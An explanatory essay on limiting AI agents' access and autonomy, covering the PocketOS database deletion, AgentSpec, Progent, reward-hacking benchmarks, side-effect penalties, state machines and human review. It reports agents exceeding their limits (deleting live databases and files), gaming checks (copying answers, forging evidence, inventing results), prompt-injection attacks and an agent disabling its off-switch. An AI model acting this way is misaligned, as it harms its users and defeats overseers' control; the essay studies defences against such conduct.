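An agent with a narrow task can still have broad access. In April 2026, PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies, was using Cursor, a coding agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company* (Leib, 2026) reports that the agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a separate copy of the system for testing, when it found a credential that didn't match. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data. The volume held the live customer database and its backups.

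*An AI agent deleted a company’s entire database in 9 seconds* (Farrant, 2026) reports that the deletion took nine seconds and the outage lasted more than 30 hours. Railway later recovered the data.

The agent's task didn't require access to live data. SecureWorld's *When the Machine Guesses* reports that the agent got this access from a token, a kind of password for programs, that it found in a file unrelated to the task. PocketOS had created the token for routine work on web domains. Railway offers tokens that cover a single project or environment, but this one covered the whole account. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Railway's Mahmoud Abdelwahab concedes that the company's interface didn't make the right choice obvious.

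The agent also had written rules against running destructive commands without the user's approval. Such rules make an action less likely, but the agent can still take it. Tom's Hardware's *Claude-powered AI coding agent deletes entire company database in 9 seconds* quotes the agent as saying it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. A model's later account of its own behaviour may be wrong, but a token limited to staging would have made the guess harmless.

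Railway's system treated the agent's request as it would have treated one from a deployment script. A script with the same token can delete a database only if a programmer wrote that command into it, whereas an agent can use any permission the token grants, including to get around an obstacle nobody foresaw. Excess access is therefore much more dangerous when the agent chooses the steps, even if the assignment stays the same. The incident supports tightening access as tasks become more open-ended, although we can't tell from one case how often such harm occurs.

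Railway has since added a 48-hour delay to all deletions that programs request, as its website already did for deletions made there. PocketOS could have used this delay to reverse the deletion immediately, although the delay would not have prevented it. Replit, another coding company, responded similarly after its agent deleted data from a live database in 2025. Fortune (2025) reports that Replit separated development databases from live ones, improved its system for restoring data and began work on a mode in which the agent can only plan.

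Delays and backups suit open-ended tasks because nobody has to predict which harmful action the agent will choose. But they work only for effects that someone can reverse, so the shop could restore a deleted customer record but not take back a sent email.

Narrower access isn't always available. Datta (2026), in *Railway's security incident*, notes that anyone with the password to a Prisma Postgres database can read and change all of it, because Prisma has no read-only passwords or passwords limited to particular tables. To give an agent less access, a customer would have to put other software between the agent and the database.

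### Checking each action against a rule

Such software can inspect each action just before the agent carries it out. Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AGENTSPEC*, present a small programming language for writing the rules. In one of their examples, a user regularly sends money to a son named Bob and wants to avoid paying some other Bob by mistake. The rule works in three steps:

1. Trigger. The agent is about to call the transfer tool, so the software pauses it.
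2. Condition. The software tests whether the recipient is someone other than a verified family member. If not, the transfer goes ahead.
3. Enforcement. If the condition holds, the software asks the user to confirm the transfer, and cancels it if the user refuses.

Other rules can stop the task, carry out a prepared action instead, or tell the model which rule it was about to break and let it plan again. In the coding tests, checking the conditions took about 3 milliseconds, while an average run took 25 seconds.

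Wang and colleagues tested hand-written rules and rules written by OpenAI's o1 model in three settings.

| Setting | Hand-written rules | Rules written by o1 |
|---|---|---|
| Coding agent with risky instructions | Flagged 333 of 422 programs | Caught 87% of risky programs |
| Household robot with hazardous instructions | Stopped every hazard | Caught 71% of hazards, and 96% of the actions they blocked were hazardous |
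| Self-driving car in eight traffic scenarios | Prevented every violation | Prevented violations in five scenarios |

The paper's abstract gives a figure of over 90% for the hand-written coding rules, but 333 of 422 is 79%. The share rises to 91% without two categories in which the agent's programs did not contain the fault the instructions asked for. The rules also raised false alarms, as people who inspected the 333 flagged programs judged 58 of them harmless and let them run.

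The robot completed 54.26% of safe tasks with the household rules, down from 58.62% without them, a relative drop of about 7%. That loss is small given that the rules stopped every hazard in the test. Without them, the robot had carried out up to 79% of the dangerous instructions in a category.

However, the test was much easier than supervising an open-ended agent, because the instructions themselves were dangerous and the researchers wrote the rules from descriptions of the same dangers. The shop's cost-cutting agent gets a harmless instruction but may invent a harmful way to follow it.

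When o1 had to generalize, it wrote some rules that were too narrow and others that were too broad. Some of its coding rules protected only the files named in its examples and missed similar ones. In an open-ended task, rules this narrow will miss new kinds of harm. To prevent harmful pouring, o1 banned all pouring, including watering a houseplant, and rules this broad will block new solutions.

### Permissions written for each task

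A fixed set of rules has to suit every task an agent might receive. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) instead describes a system that writes a new set of permissions, called a policy, for each task. The system is designed to stop prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or email that the agent will read.

Suppose a user asks an agent to do whatever an email from Alice requests. Progent handles the task as follows:

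1. A language model reads the user's request and writes a policy that permits only a search for Alice's email. Progent blocks every tool call that the policy doesn't permit.
2. Alice's email asks for a summary of recent messages, posted on the chat service Slack. The model proposes adding tools for reading email and posting to Slack. This widens the policy, so it needs approval.
3. The agent looks up the user's Slack name. The model then restricts the posting tool to that one recipient. This narrows the policy, so it takes effect automatically.
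4. One of the recent messages contains a hidden instruction to forward the whole inbox to a stranger. The policy doesn't include sending email, so Progent blocks the attempt, and the agent carries on with the summary.

Progent doesn't rely on the language model to judge whether an update widens or narrows the policy. Let A(P) be the set of tool calls that policy P allows. A solver, which is a program that settles logical questions exactly, checks whether the new policy P′ satisfies

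A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

If it does, every call that P′ allows was already allowed under P, and the update takes effect. Otherwise, the update needs approval. So an attacker who deceives the language model can't obtain new permissions without approval.

On AgentDojo, a set of simulated banking, travel, chat and office tasks, Progent reduced the share of successful attacks from 39.9% to 1.0%. The initial policy without updates reduced it to 2.5%. On a second benchmark, ASB, the share fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. Shi and colleagues report that Progent did not reduce how often the agent completed its legitimate tasks. Only 6% of the updates on AgentDojo needed approval.

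To imitate a careless user, the software in these tests approved every request to widen a policy, so the results show that the language model rarely proposed the permissions an attacker wanted, but not how much protection the approval step adds. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) warns that updates may loosen the limits by mistake when a tool returns hostile instructions, and a careless approver would not prevent this.

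Progent's ability to add permissions during a task may explain why it reports no loss of useful work, while AgentSpec's household rules caused a small loss. The benchmarks also differ too much to compare the results directly. Progent's tasks were mostly specific requests, from which a model can infer the necessary tools. It can infer much less from "Lower refund costs this quarter." If the first policy is narrow, the cost-cutting agent will need approval for far more than 6% of updates, but a broad policy will provide little protection.

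Shi and colleagues also exclude attacks that need only the permissions the task requires, such as persuading a shopping agent to prefer the attacker's product. Specification gaming often requires no extra permissions either. If the cost-cutting agent needs to edit the returns page to clarify the instructions there, it can use the same permission to hide the refund form.

### Removing the opportunity to cheat

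Removing access that an agent doesn't need for honest work has little effect on how often it succeeds. Thaman tested this in the Reward Hacking Benchmark by comparing the ordinary environment with a hardened one that combined four measures. Averaged over all models and tasks, the exploit rate fell from 6.5% to 0.8%, while the success rate fell only from 83.2% to 82.8%. The table also shows the effect of each measure alone.

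| Measure | What it does | Exploit rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | Leaves grading scripts and leftover data near the agent's files | 6.5% |
| Randomized outputs | Changes file names or adds a code that later steps must reproduce | 5.2% |
| Step verification | Checks for evidence that the agent did each step | 4.4% |
| Reduced file access | Shows the agent only the folders it needs | 4.1% |
| Protected grading | Runs the grader where the agent can't alter it, and rejects malformed answers | 3.8% |
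| All four | | 0.8% |

Protected grading and reduced file access contributed most, and both limit what the agent can reach. No single measure came close to the combined result. If each had removed its share of exploits independently, the combined rate would have been 1.3%, so the measures seem to complement each other.

With reduced file access, the agent kept its command line and Python tools. It could read the task folder, write to an output folder and use a third folder for rough work, but it could not see anything else in the workspace. The o3 model had solved one task by copying the answers from a leftover file. When Thaman removed the folder containing that file, o3 solved the task legitimately.

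These measures had so little downside because they blocked shortcuts without making honest work much harder. A blunter limit restricts both shortcuts and honest work. For example, the coarser controls in Pan and colleagues' traffic simulation reduced harm but applied to good and bad driving alike.

Thaman could tell which folders each step needed because the benchmark sets the steps in advance. The shop can't tell which folders its cost-cutting agent will need at each step, but it can still block the agent's access to its refund figures because it knows where they are.

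### Penalizing side effects

Another approach limits the effects of actions instead of listing the permitted ones. In *Conservative Agency*, Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019) propose attainable utility preservation, which gives an agent auxiliary goals alongside its main one. The agent doesn't have to achieve the auxiliary goals, but it loses reward if an action changes how well it could achieve them. Breaking a vase interferes with every goal that involves the vase, so the penalty can protect the vase even if the designer never mentions vases.

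The penalty for taking action a in situation s is

penalty(s, a) = Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

where ∅ means doing nothing. Qᵢ(s, a) is the total reward the agent could expect on auxiliary goal i if it took action a and then pursued that goal as well as possible, with later rewards counting slightly less. If R is the reward for the main goal, the agent maximizes

R(s, a) − λ × penalty(s, a) / Σᵢ Qᵢ(s, ∅)

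where λ sets the strength of the penalty.

Suppose the shop's agent has three auxiliary goals, each worth 10 if it does nothing. Deleting old order records would make refund claims harder to prove and earn 0.5 on the main goal, but it would leave the auxiliary goals at 2, 10 and 4. The penalty is 8 + 0 + 6 = 14. With λ = 0.67, the agent's overall reward is 0.5 − 0.67 × 14/30 = 0.19. Better packing would earn only 0.3 but would change only one auxiliary goal, by 1, for an overall reward of 0.28. The agent therefore improves the packing.

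The formula penalizes gains as well as losses. An agent that disables its own off-switch becomes better able to achieve almost any goal, and a penalty on losses alone would not discourage this.

Turner and colleagues tested the method in five small grid worlds, where the agent could cause side effects such as pushing a crate irreversibly into a corner or bumping into a person. They generated the auxiliary goals at random. As few as five were enough to discourage side effects, which suggests that very different goals often depend on the same things.

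In one test, the basic version failed to stop the agent from disabling its off-switch. It compared each action with doing nothing for one step, after which the agent could still have disabled the switch. The penalty was therefore only 1, whereas a comparison with an actual shutdown would have given 250. Turner and colleagues propose simulating several steps ahead to fix this.

Too strong a penalty makes the agent useless. When λ was greater than 1, the agent never completed its task, because doing so ended the episode and any chance of achieving the auxiliary goals. Turner and colleagues suggest choosing λ according to how likely the main goal is to be wrong. This would justify a larger λ for vague, open-ended goals, as long as the agent can still do useful work.

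The method would suit the PocketOS problem better than the shop's. Deleting a database destroys the means to achieve many goals, but ignoring customers' emails is a form of doing nothing, which carries no penalty. Hiding the refund form might carry only a small penalty, because the agent could easily restore it. The method also needs an estimate of every Qᵢ for each action. An agent can learn these in a grid world with five possible actions, but estimating them for a whole business would be far harder.

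### General tools and isolated environments

A list of permitted tools barely restricts an agent if one of them is a command line, which can delete files, send messages, install programs and call almost any online service. The PocketOS agent deleted the database with curl, a standard program for sending web requests. Programmers use curl for harmless work every day, so few people would put it on a list of dangerous tools.

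Searching commands for dangerous words can miss destructive ones. Wang and colleagues give the example of a check for "rm", the usual command for deleting files, but an agent can also erase a file by overwriting it or running a short Python program. It may do so by accident. Tom's Hardware's *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev’s entire profile directory during routine backup* describes an agent that mistook a user's home directory for a temporary backup. In another case, Fadilpašić (2026) reports in *'I broke something'* that an agent deleted 48,000 files in just over 100 seconds. A person watching would have had little time to intervene.

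A better solution is to let the agent keep its general tools but run it in an isolated environment, as in the hardened benchmark. A coding agent can work on a copy of the software with no passwords for the live system. If it deletes everything, the developer can make another copy. Open-ended work benefits most because the agent can try any strategy inside the copy.

Isolation has to cover the network as well as the files. In AISI's misconfigured cybersecurity test, the model used an outside service to try to reach the institute's own systems. The shop's agent also can't stay isolated for its whole task, because a refund policy saves no money until it applies to real customers. Railway lets customers collect proposed changes in a list, and the changes take effect only when someone deploys them. The shop could likewise let its agent prepare changes freely and decide for itself when to release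 them.

### Harmless actions that combine into harm

Rules about single actions can miss a harmful sequence. One of the household robot's instructions was to fill a mug with water and pour it onto a laptop. Every step before the pouring is harmless, and pouring can be harmless too, such as when the robot waters a houseplant. The AgentSpec rule therefore checks the target just before the robot pours, and stops the robot unless the target is on a list of things that may get wet. This rule prevented 96 hazardous cases.

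The rule worked because the people who wrote it knew which step would complete the harm. The rules written by o1 failed to stop the robot from heating a kettle that was dangerous to heat because it already contained wine. In AgentSpec, a rule's condition can check the agent's earlier actions, but someone still has to think of the dangerous combination of actions.

The number of possible tool combinations grows much faster than the number of tools. Ten tools form 45 pairs, and 40 form 780. The cost-cutting agent might reasonably need to read customer records and write to suppliers, but together those permissions would let it send customers' addresses to a supplier.

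Restricting arguments can break such a combination without removing either tool. Progent did this by limiting Slack messages to one recipient. The shop could let its agent send suppliers only product codes and numbers of returns. This is easier when the shop knows what the agent will need to tell suppliers, so it suits the complaints agent better than the cost-cutting one.

### Unforeseen needs and temporary permissions

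An open-ended task may also need a tool that nobody thought to provide. Suppose one courier's sorting machine causes most of the shop's returns, and only the courier's records show this. Withholding those records would make honest work harder without making cheating harder, as withholding the shop's packing records would.

Temporary permissions let the shop start with a short list and add to it. The agent asks for access to the courier's records, gets it for two days and then loses it. If it needs 20 such permissions over a 90-day quarter, it holds 40 permission-days in total, compared with 1,800 if it had all 20 throughout. This makes it much less likely to have a dangerous permission available when it meets an unexpected obstacle.

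An expiry date on tokens would also have helped PocketOS, whose agent found a long-lived token left over from other work. Railway now recommends a connection that issues short-lived tokens for the projects a user selects and doesn't store them on the user's disk.

When a temporary permission expires, the agent keeps the information it has already obtained. If it reads customers' addresses on Monday, it can put them in an email on Thursday, after its access to the records has expired. The shop also has to decide on every request, and an agent with an open-ended task will make more of them. If the shop grants each one automatically, the agent can eventually use any tool it asks for, though not all of them at once.

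## Fixing the order of steps with a state machine

A state machine can both stop the shop's agent from refunding an old order and make it answer the customer, whereas an action limit can only do the first. A state machine is a set of named stages, or states, with fixed rules for which stage can follow which. A program enforces the rules, and the model works inside the stages. Whoever builds the state machine has to know the stages in advance, and for an open-ended task they often don't.

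### A state machine for refunds

A state machine has four parts:

- a finite set of states S
- a starting state s₀
- a set of end states F, where the process stops
- a transition function δ, which determines the next state

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *StateFlow*, applied this idea to language models. In their version, δ depends on the current state s and on h, the record of everything that has happened so far:

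next state = δ(s, h)

A designer usually writes δ as a list of allowed transitions, each with a condition. The shop's refund workflow could look like this:

| State | What happens there | Next state |
|---|---|---|
| Classify (start) | The model labels the message | Look up if the label is "refund", otherwise Person |
| Look up | The program searches for the order | Check date if it finds one, otherwise Person |
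| Check date | The program calculates the order's age | Pay if it is under 30 days, otherwise Decline |
| Pay | The program refunds the original card | Closed if the payment succeeds, otherwise Person |
| Decline | The program sends a standard refusal | Closed |
| Person (end) | An employee takes over | |
| Closed (end) | The case is over | |

The model chooses the label, and the program makes every other decision. A wrong label can start a refund that nobody requested, but it can't produce a refund for a two-month-old order, because every route to Pay goes through Check date. The program also can't close a case without paying the customer or sending a refusal.

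This machine has nine transitions and only five possible routes from start to end. The complaints agent has three tools and can call them in 59,049 different sequences over ten actions. By this measure, the state machine is a very strong constraint.

### StateFlow and SHERPA

Wu and colleagues tested their design on database questions, which a model answers by writing queries. Their state machine had states for inspecting the tables, writing a query and verifying the result. Whenever the database returned an error, the program moved to an error state with its own instructions. They compared the design with ReAct, a common agent design in which the model reasons before each action. They also tried describing the recommended order of steps in ReAct's prompt.

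| Method | Success with GPT-3.5 | Success with GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 50.7% | 60.2% |
| ReAct with the steps in its prompt | 57.7% | 57.9% |
| State machine | 63.7% | 69.3% |

Describing the steps achieved about half of the state machine's gain with GPT-3.5 and none of it with GPT-4. The state machine also cost about a fifth as much to run with GPT-3.5, mainly because each state needed only a short prompt. Removing the error state lowered GPT-3.5's success rate to 58.8%.

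*SHERPA* makes the machine hierarchical, so that a state can contain smaller states. A transition that leaves the outer state applies to every state inside it. If the shop put all its working states inside one called Open case, a single transition to Closed could handle a customer who withdraws the request at any point. In SHERPA, either a fixed rule or the model can choose between the allowed transitions.

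In *SHERPA*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared simple state machines with direct prompting on three tasks, each with five models. The state machines did better in 12 of the 15 cases. The average gain was 6.6 percentage points for naming the classes in a software design, 2.4 for writing code and 1.1 for answering questions about a scene. The paper gives larger averages for the last two because it leaves out the models that did not improve. Naming classes was the task with well-established expert practice and little training data, so the state machine could supply knowledge the models lacked.

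Smaller models improved on every task, while the larger versions improved in only three of six cases. Chen and colleagues developed the state machines using small models, which may have given those models an advantage.

### Blueprint First, Model Second

In both StateFlow and SHERPA, the model may choose some of the transitions. *Blueprint First, Model Second* (Qiu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) leaves them all to the program. An expert writes the procedure as ordinary code, which calls the model for bounded subtasks, such as choosing a restaurant from a list. To prevent a travel plan from repeating a restaurant, the program records those already used and removes them from the list before the model chooses, so the model can't repeat one even if it ignores every instruction.

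On TravelPlanner, a test of planning trips under many constraints, 35.56% of the program's plans passed every check. The best baseline, a multi-agent system called ATLAS, reached 18.00% with the same model, Claude Sonnet 4, and ReAct reached 10.40%.

The program may have been tested on different tasks from ATLAS and ReAct, which would make the comparison less direct. Its pass rates all correspond to whole numbers of plans out of 180, the size of the benchmark's validation set (35.56% is 64 plans), while the rates for ATLAS and ReAct fit the 1,000-task test set. The paper also reports only 11 violations of commonsense rules in 1,000 plans, which contradicts its own figure of about 46% of plans breaking at least one.

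The program did slightly worse than ATLAS on explicit requests such as a budget limit, satisfying all of them in 38.9% of plans compared with 42.0%. A state machine enforces only the rules its designer includes, and Qiu and colleagues had concentrated on unstated ones. They say that further checks would close the gap.

The program might have outscored the baselines only because its author gave it more information about the rules. To test this, Qiu and colleagues added all of the program's rules to the baselines' prompts and ran 100 tasks. The program scored 37.2, ATLAS 24.5 and ReAct 17.0, which suggests that enforcing rules works better than stating them in a prompt. However, it is unclear what these scores measure, because the paper describes them as the average share of constraints satisfied, but its main results put that share at about 71% for the program.

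### Gains in reliability and gains in safety

These experiments measure reliability, meaning how often a system completes its task correctly. Most of the papers do not measure safety, meaning how often the system does something harmful along the way. A reliable system can still be unsafe, because if the shop added a harmful stage, such as one that requires a notarized receipt before every refund, the program would carry it out perfectly.

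Qiu and colleagues report a rare safety figure, from a system that diagnoses memory failures on servers. One diagnostic command briefly freezes the server, which disrupts service for any connected customers, so the program refuses to run it until the server has stopped receiving traffic. Before this check was added, about six incidents per quarter involved running the command on a live server. Afterwards there were none. At the old rate, the chance of a quarter without incidents would be about 0.2%, so luck is an unlikely explanation. But this was not a controlled experiment, and other changes to the servers or procedures could have contributed.

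Whoever writes the state machine can also build specification gaming into it. In *Learning to Construct Practical Agentic Systems*, Kumar, Lei and colleagues (2026) had AI models write fixed workflows and improve them based on their test scores. On three tasks, the resulting programs ignored the tools the researchers had supplied and found the answers by matching text patterns and searching. Most of these shortcuts also worked on new examples, so they did no harm there. But if the shop asked an AI to write a refund machine that minimizes costs, the AI could build in an exploit that affects every customer.

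### A permitted transition does not prove that the step was done

Suppose the complaints agent must investigate a claim before it replies. If the program moves on whenever the agent reports that its investigation is complete, the agent can skip the work and still follow every rule about the order of steps. Huang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *StateGate*, address this by giving each state s a completion test

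pₛ(e) ∈ {0, 1}

where e is evidence the program can observe. A stage then works as follows:

1. The program gives the agent the instructions and tools for the current stage only.
2. The agent does the work and records its progress in a file.
3. A separate validator disregards that record and inspects what the agent has produced, for example by counting files or reading a particular field.
4. If the work passes, the program updates the official state, which the agent can't edit. If not, it gives the agent a list of what is missing and repeats the stage. After a set number of failures, it stops the run.

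Huang, Fu and colleagues tried this on a software audit that required finding a hidden flaw in the login process. An agent with one long prompt converted only six files into readable code and missed the flaw. Another system had fixed stages with checks between them but relied on the agent's own reports within each stage. It converted 25,232 files, analysed 19 and also missed the flaw. StateGate converted 178 files, analysed all of them and found it. This was a single task, and the paper gives no results from repeated runs, so the outcome may be partly due to chance.

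The paper also argues mathematically that such checks make compliance certain. If a model follows each of 20 written rules 98% of the time, independently, it follows all of them in only 67% of runs. With external checks that each fail 0.1% of the time, that rises to 98%, and with perfect checks to 100%. But even a perfect check guarantees only that the agent won't advance without evidence, not that it will succeed. If the agent can't finish a stage, the program stops the run.

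The evidence can also be false. Agents in the Reward Hacking Benchmark forged intermediate steps, and a check that counts files will accept empty ones. Each completion test is a proxy that an agent can game, so it works best when faking the evidence is harder than doing the work. For example, a log of database queries kept by the program is better proof that the complaints agent looked up an order than the agent's own summary.

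A test can also be so weak that everything passes it. StateGate's software looks for such tests by damaging sample files and confirming that they fail the relevant test.

Some constraints can't become checks. StateGate converts a rule only if a program can check it mechanically, the work leaves lasting evidence, the rule applies at the boundary between two stages, and deleting the original sentence from the prompt loses nothing. "Reply within two days" could meet these conditions, but "do not sacrifice customers' goodwill to save money" could not, so it has to stay in the prompt, where compliance depends on the model. The cost-cutting agent's task involves many more such rules than the refund workflow does.

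### Tasks whose steps nobody can list

State machines are easiest to build for the least open-ended tasks. Qiu and colleagues recommend general-purpose agents for open-ended problems. Their own program failed some tasks in ScienceWorld, a text simulation of school science. These tasks, on plant growth and genetics, required discoveries that no fixed procedure could anticipate, and ReAct failed them too.

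When the steps are known, listing them takes little work. Three of Qiu and colleagues' programs ranged from 87 to 332 lines of code. People and AI agents wrote 53 workflows together, and more than 90% were usable within five rounds of discussion. Some of the others stalled because the business's rules contradicted each other.

Businesses seem to favour tasks that suit this approach. In *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025), 16 of 20 case studies used predefined workflows. One agent always checked insurance coverage, then medical necessity, then risks. The teams limited autonomy to keep their systems controllable.

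A state machine takes away almost nothing useful from the refund workflow, but a complete one for the cost-cutting agent would rule out most of the strategies that make an agent worth using. Contrary to the thesis, this kind of constraint may therefore work best when it is weaker for more open-ended tasks. Designers have tried to avoid this problem by leaving the agent free within each stage, letting the machine grow during the run, and adding states that call a person.

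### Fixed stages with freedom inside them

In Qi, Zhang and colleagues' *LLM-as-Code* (2026), a program controls the loops and branches, but the model may use any tool or method within each call. In a search for security flaws, for example, the model chooses where to look while the program limits the number of steps and determines when the loop ends. The model's judgments can also trigger further functions, so nobody has to specify the full sequence in advance.

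The shop could divide its cost-cutting task in a similar way:

| Stage | What the agent decides | What must happen before the next stage |
|---|---|---|
| Investigate | Which problems to study, and how | The agent files a cause and the records that support it |
| Propose | Which change to make | The agent files the exact change and lists who it affects |
| Approve | Nothing | A manager accepts the proposal |
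| Apply | Nothing | The program makes the approved change |
| Measure | Nothing | The program compares refunds and complaints for 30 days |

The agent has read-only access while it investigates, so it can try any line of inquiry without affecting customers. It can find the badly packed product or a cause that nobody considered. It can also propose hiding the refund form, but the state machine prevents that proposal from taking effect until a manager has seen it.

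Most of the protection comes from making every route to Apply go through Approve. The shop can guarantee this without listing the steps of an investigation, because it only needs to know which actions affect customers. That is much easier to know in advance than how the agent will find a solution.

### Adding states during the run

*Separable Pathways for Causal Reasoning* (Alderete, Benthall and colleagues, 2026) tested a state machine that can grow while it runs. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to place objects on a device to work out which ones activated it. After a few activations, the rule changed without warning. In the hardest version, the new rule required three particular objects out of five.

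The researchers compared three agents, with 50 runs each. One had no state machine, and another had four fixed states: test single objects, test combinations, evaluate hypotheses and verify. The third had the same four states plus monitors. A smaller model scored the evidence for each kind of surprise from 0 to 10, and the program could add a new state if a score was at least 6. For example, if a rule seemed to have stopped working, the program added a state with instructions for investigating the change and notified the agent.

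| Result | No machine | Fixed machine | Expandable machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct in all runs | 70% | 68% | 90% |
| Submitted an answer just after the rule changed, without testing again | 14% | 28% | 6% |
| Correct when the agent had tested again | 73% | 94% | 95% |

The fixed state machine improved the agent's reasoning but not its overall result. With it, the agent tested more systematically and so triggered the rule change more often, but then often submitted the old answer because none of the machine's states included checking whether a rule had changed. A procedure that omits an important possibility can thus cancel out its own benefits. In easier versions of the task, the agent was correct in 77% of runs with the fixed machine and 87% without a machine, although that difference could be chance.

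The expandable machine largely solved this problem, but Alderete and colleagues had written all its extra states beforehand. They acknowledge that a larger fixed machine could in principle have included those states from the start, and they did not test one. The expandable machine also brought no reliable gain when the device worked only 70% of the time or when the order of the objects mattered, even though it had states for both. It can respond to situations that a designer foresaw, so it is more flexible but not fully open-ended.

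An agent that wrote its own states could handle more situations, but it could also create a route around a safeguard. For example, if the cost-cutting agent added a transition from Investigate straight to Apply, it could skip the manager's approval. To prevent this, a program can test every change by temporarily removing Approve from the machine and checking whether any route from the start still reaches Apply. If one does, the program rejects the change. With this check in place, the agent could add as many investigative states as it liked.

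### States that call a person

A machine can also have a state for situations its designer did not foresee. Lei, Chen and Zhang (2026), in *MarkovSim*, built an agent that runs engineering simulations, such as calculating the stress in a loaded structure. It plans the work with an engineer, then generates, verifies and, if necessary, repairs each step. From verification, it can enter a state called ASK_HUMAN for either of two reasons:

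- The agent is uncertain, or a decision is important enough to need an engineer's judgment.
- A step has failed a fixed number of times.

A separate EXCEPTION state pauses the work if the agent itself breaks down. The system passed 16 of 18 runs on six test problems. Another AI agent played the engineer, so the results don't show how well real engineers would respond.

A program can count failed attempts and then ask a person for help, but only the model can report that it is uncertain. Lei and colleagues note that agents often make unstated assumptions instead of asking. In the shop, a program could call a person after three failed attempts to find an order, but it would have more trouble noticing that the cost-cutting agent had confidently misunderstood why customers return a product.

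Stopping is also useful when the program has no procedure for a case. Qiu and colleagues' system for sorting app crashes has no steps for one type of crash, so it reports that no handler exists. Elsewhere, they removed a check that stopped the server program when it had no data to analyse, and the model then invented a memory leak to explain the failure.

### Fixed pipelines compared with free agents

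In one of the broadest direct comparisons, Kumar and colleagues built fixed workflows for 19 tasks, including medical calculations, tax rules and trip planning, and gave a ReAct agent the same tools. With DeepSeek-V3.1, the workflows had an average accuracy score of 0.64 and the agent 0.56. The workflows also cost less than half as much. On the tax problems, the workflows scored 0.50 and the agent 0.15.

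The free agent did better on seven of the 19 tasks. One was a simulation of retail customer service, the task closest to the shop's complaints agent, where it scored 0.56 against 0.52. The researchers had spent about six weeks designing and tuning their systems, while the free agent in this comparison used a default prompt. The free agent often failed because it called tools incorrectly, a weakness that better models may not share.

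Other studies find that the advantage depends on the difficulty of the task. *It Takes Workflows to Evolve Better Workflows* (2026) compared a single agent with a workflow that coordinates several agents, giving both the same computing budget and the same small model. On questions about long documents, the single agent scored 48.0% and the workflow 40.5%. On a version the researchers had made harder, the workflow scored 51.6% and the single agent 12.3%. The researchers were looking for tasks that a single agent can't solve, so the size of that gap is weak evidence about ordinary work. In *Rethinking the Value of Multi-Agent Workflow* (2026), a single agent performed as well as automatically designed workflows that combined different models.

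*Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026) cites an older example from software repair. Agentless fixed bugs in three set stages (find the fault, repair it, validate the repair) and did better than the agents of its time that chose their own steps.

The next table shows how the gap varies between models. For the freer system, it uses ReAct in the text game, the best available baseline for travel plans, and the model's own leaderboard result for computer use.

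| Task | Model | Freer system | Program-controlled system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Household tasks in a text game | GPT-3.5 | 55.5% | 83.3% |
| Household tasks in a text game | Claude Sonnet 4 | 91.0% | 97.0% |
| Travel plans | GPT-5.2 | 15.6% | 34.1% |
| Travel plans | Claude Sonnet 4 | 18.0% | 35.6% |
| Travel plans | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 35.0% | 40.0% |
| Computer use | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72.1% | 86.8% |

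In the text game, the gap shrank from 28 percentage points to 6 as models improved, but the state machine removed about the same share of failures each time: 62% with GPT-3.5 and two thirds with Claude Sonnet 4. The two experiments used different machines, so this may be a coincidence. The travel results show no clear trend, partly because Qiu and colleagues did not run ATLAS with GPT-5.2. The computer-use figures come from Qi and colleagues. They built their system for the three kinds of task compared and took the other result from a public leaderboard.

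Better models have therefore narrowed the gap on some tasks but have not closed it. The newest models in the table are much weaker than the best models available in December 2026, so the gap may be smaller now.

Qi and colleagues argue that better models can't remove the underlying problem, because small errors accumulate over a long task. A model that gets each decision right 99% of the time will get 50 in a row right in only 61% of runs. This calculation assumes that the agent never corrects a mistake, but capable agents often do. And at 99.99% per decision, the agent would succeed in 99.5% of runs. A programmed sequence would then be worth the loss of flexibility mainly where one failure in 200 runs is too many, such as when a step can delete a customer database.

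## Human approval and monitoring of freer agents

A state machine can guarantee that a proposal reaches a manager before it takes effect, but not that the manager reads it properly. A freer agent needs more of the manager's attention because it takes more actions and fewer of them are predictable. The available evidence suggests that people are bad at approving a long series of actions one by one. More open-ended tasks may therefore need a different kind of review rather than more review.

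### Five forms of review

| Form | What the shop's manager does | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Approval of each action | Accepts or refuses every email, refund and edit | The manager stops reading |
| Approval of a plan | Reads the agent's proposed approach before it starts | The agent departs from the plan, or the plan omits the harmful detail |
| Checkpoints | Approves only certain actions, such as changes to the returns page | The harm comes from an action that isn't on the list |
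| Monitoring with the power to interrupt | Watches the agent work and stops it if necessary | The harm happens before the manager reacts |
| Inspection of the result | Checks the finished work | The harm is irreversible or slow to appear |

Approval can prevent a harmful action, while monitoring and inspection can only limit the damage. The latter two work best when the action's effects are slow or reversible. Monitoring would hardly have been quick enough to stop the PocketOS deletion, which took nine seconds.

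Inspection often relies on evidence the agent supplies. Osmani's *Agentic Autonomy Levels* describes how programmers who delegate a bounded task check passing tests and screenshots instead of watching the agent. This saves a lot of time, but an agent can produce misleading evidence, such as the fake C compiler's test results.

### Levels of autonomy by the user's role

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines autonomy as how far an agent's developers intend it to operate without its user. It names each of its five levels after the role left to the user. The last column applies the levels to the shop's cost-cutting agent.

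| Level | User's role | How the work is divided | In the shop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The user plans and decides, and the agent helps on request | The manager investigates returns and asks for summaries of complaints |
| 2 | Collaborator | Both plan and act, and the user can take over at any time | The manager studies the packing while the agent reads complaints |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent leads and asks for expertise and preferences | The agent asks which products matter most to the shop |
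| 4 | Approver | The agent asks only when it is stuck or about to do something consequential | The agent asks before it changes the returns page |
| 5 | Observer | The user can read the logs and press an emergency off-switch | The manager watches |

Feng and colleagues illustrate all five levels with the same model, the same tools and the same request to explain the economic impact of generative AI in the United States. Only the supervision changes, so the task is equally open-ended at every level. Conversely, an agent that runs calculations in the background all day without supervision is highly autonomous, even though its task leaves it little to decide.

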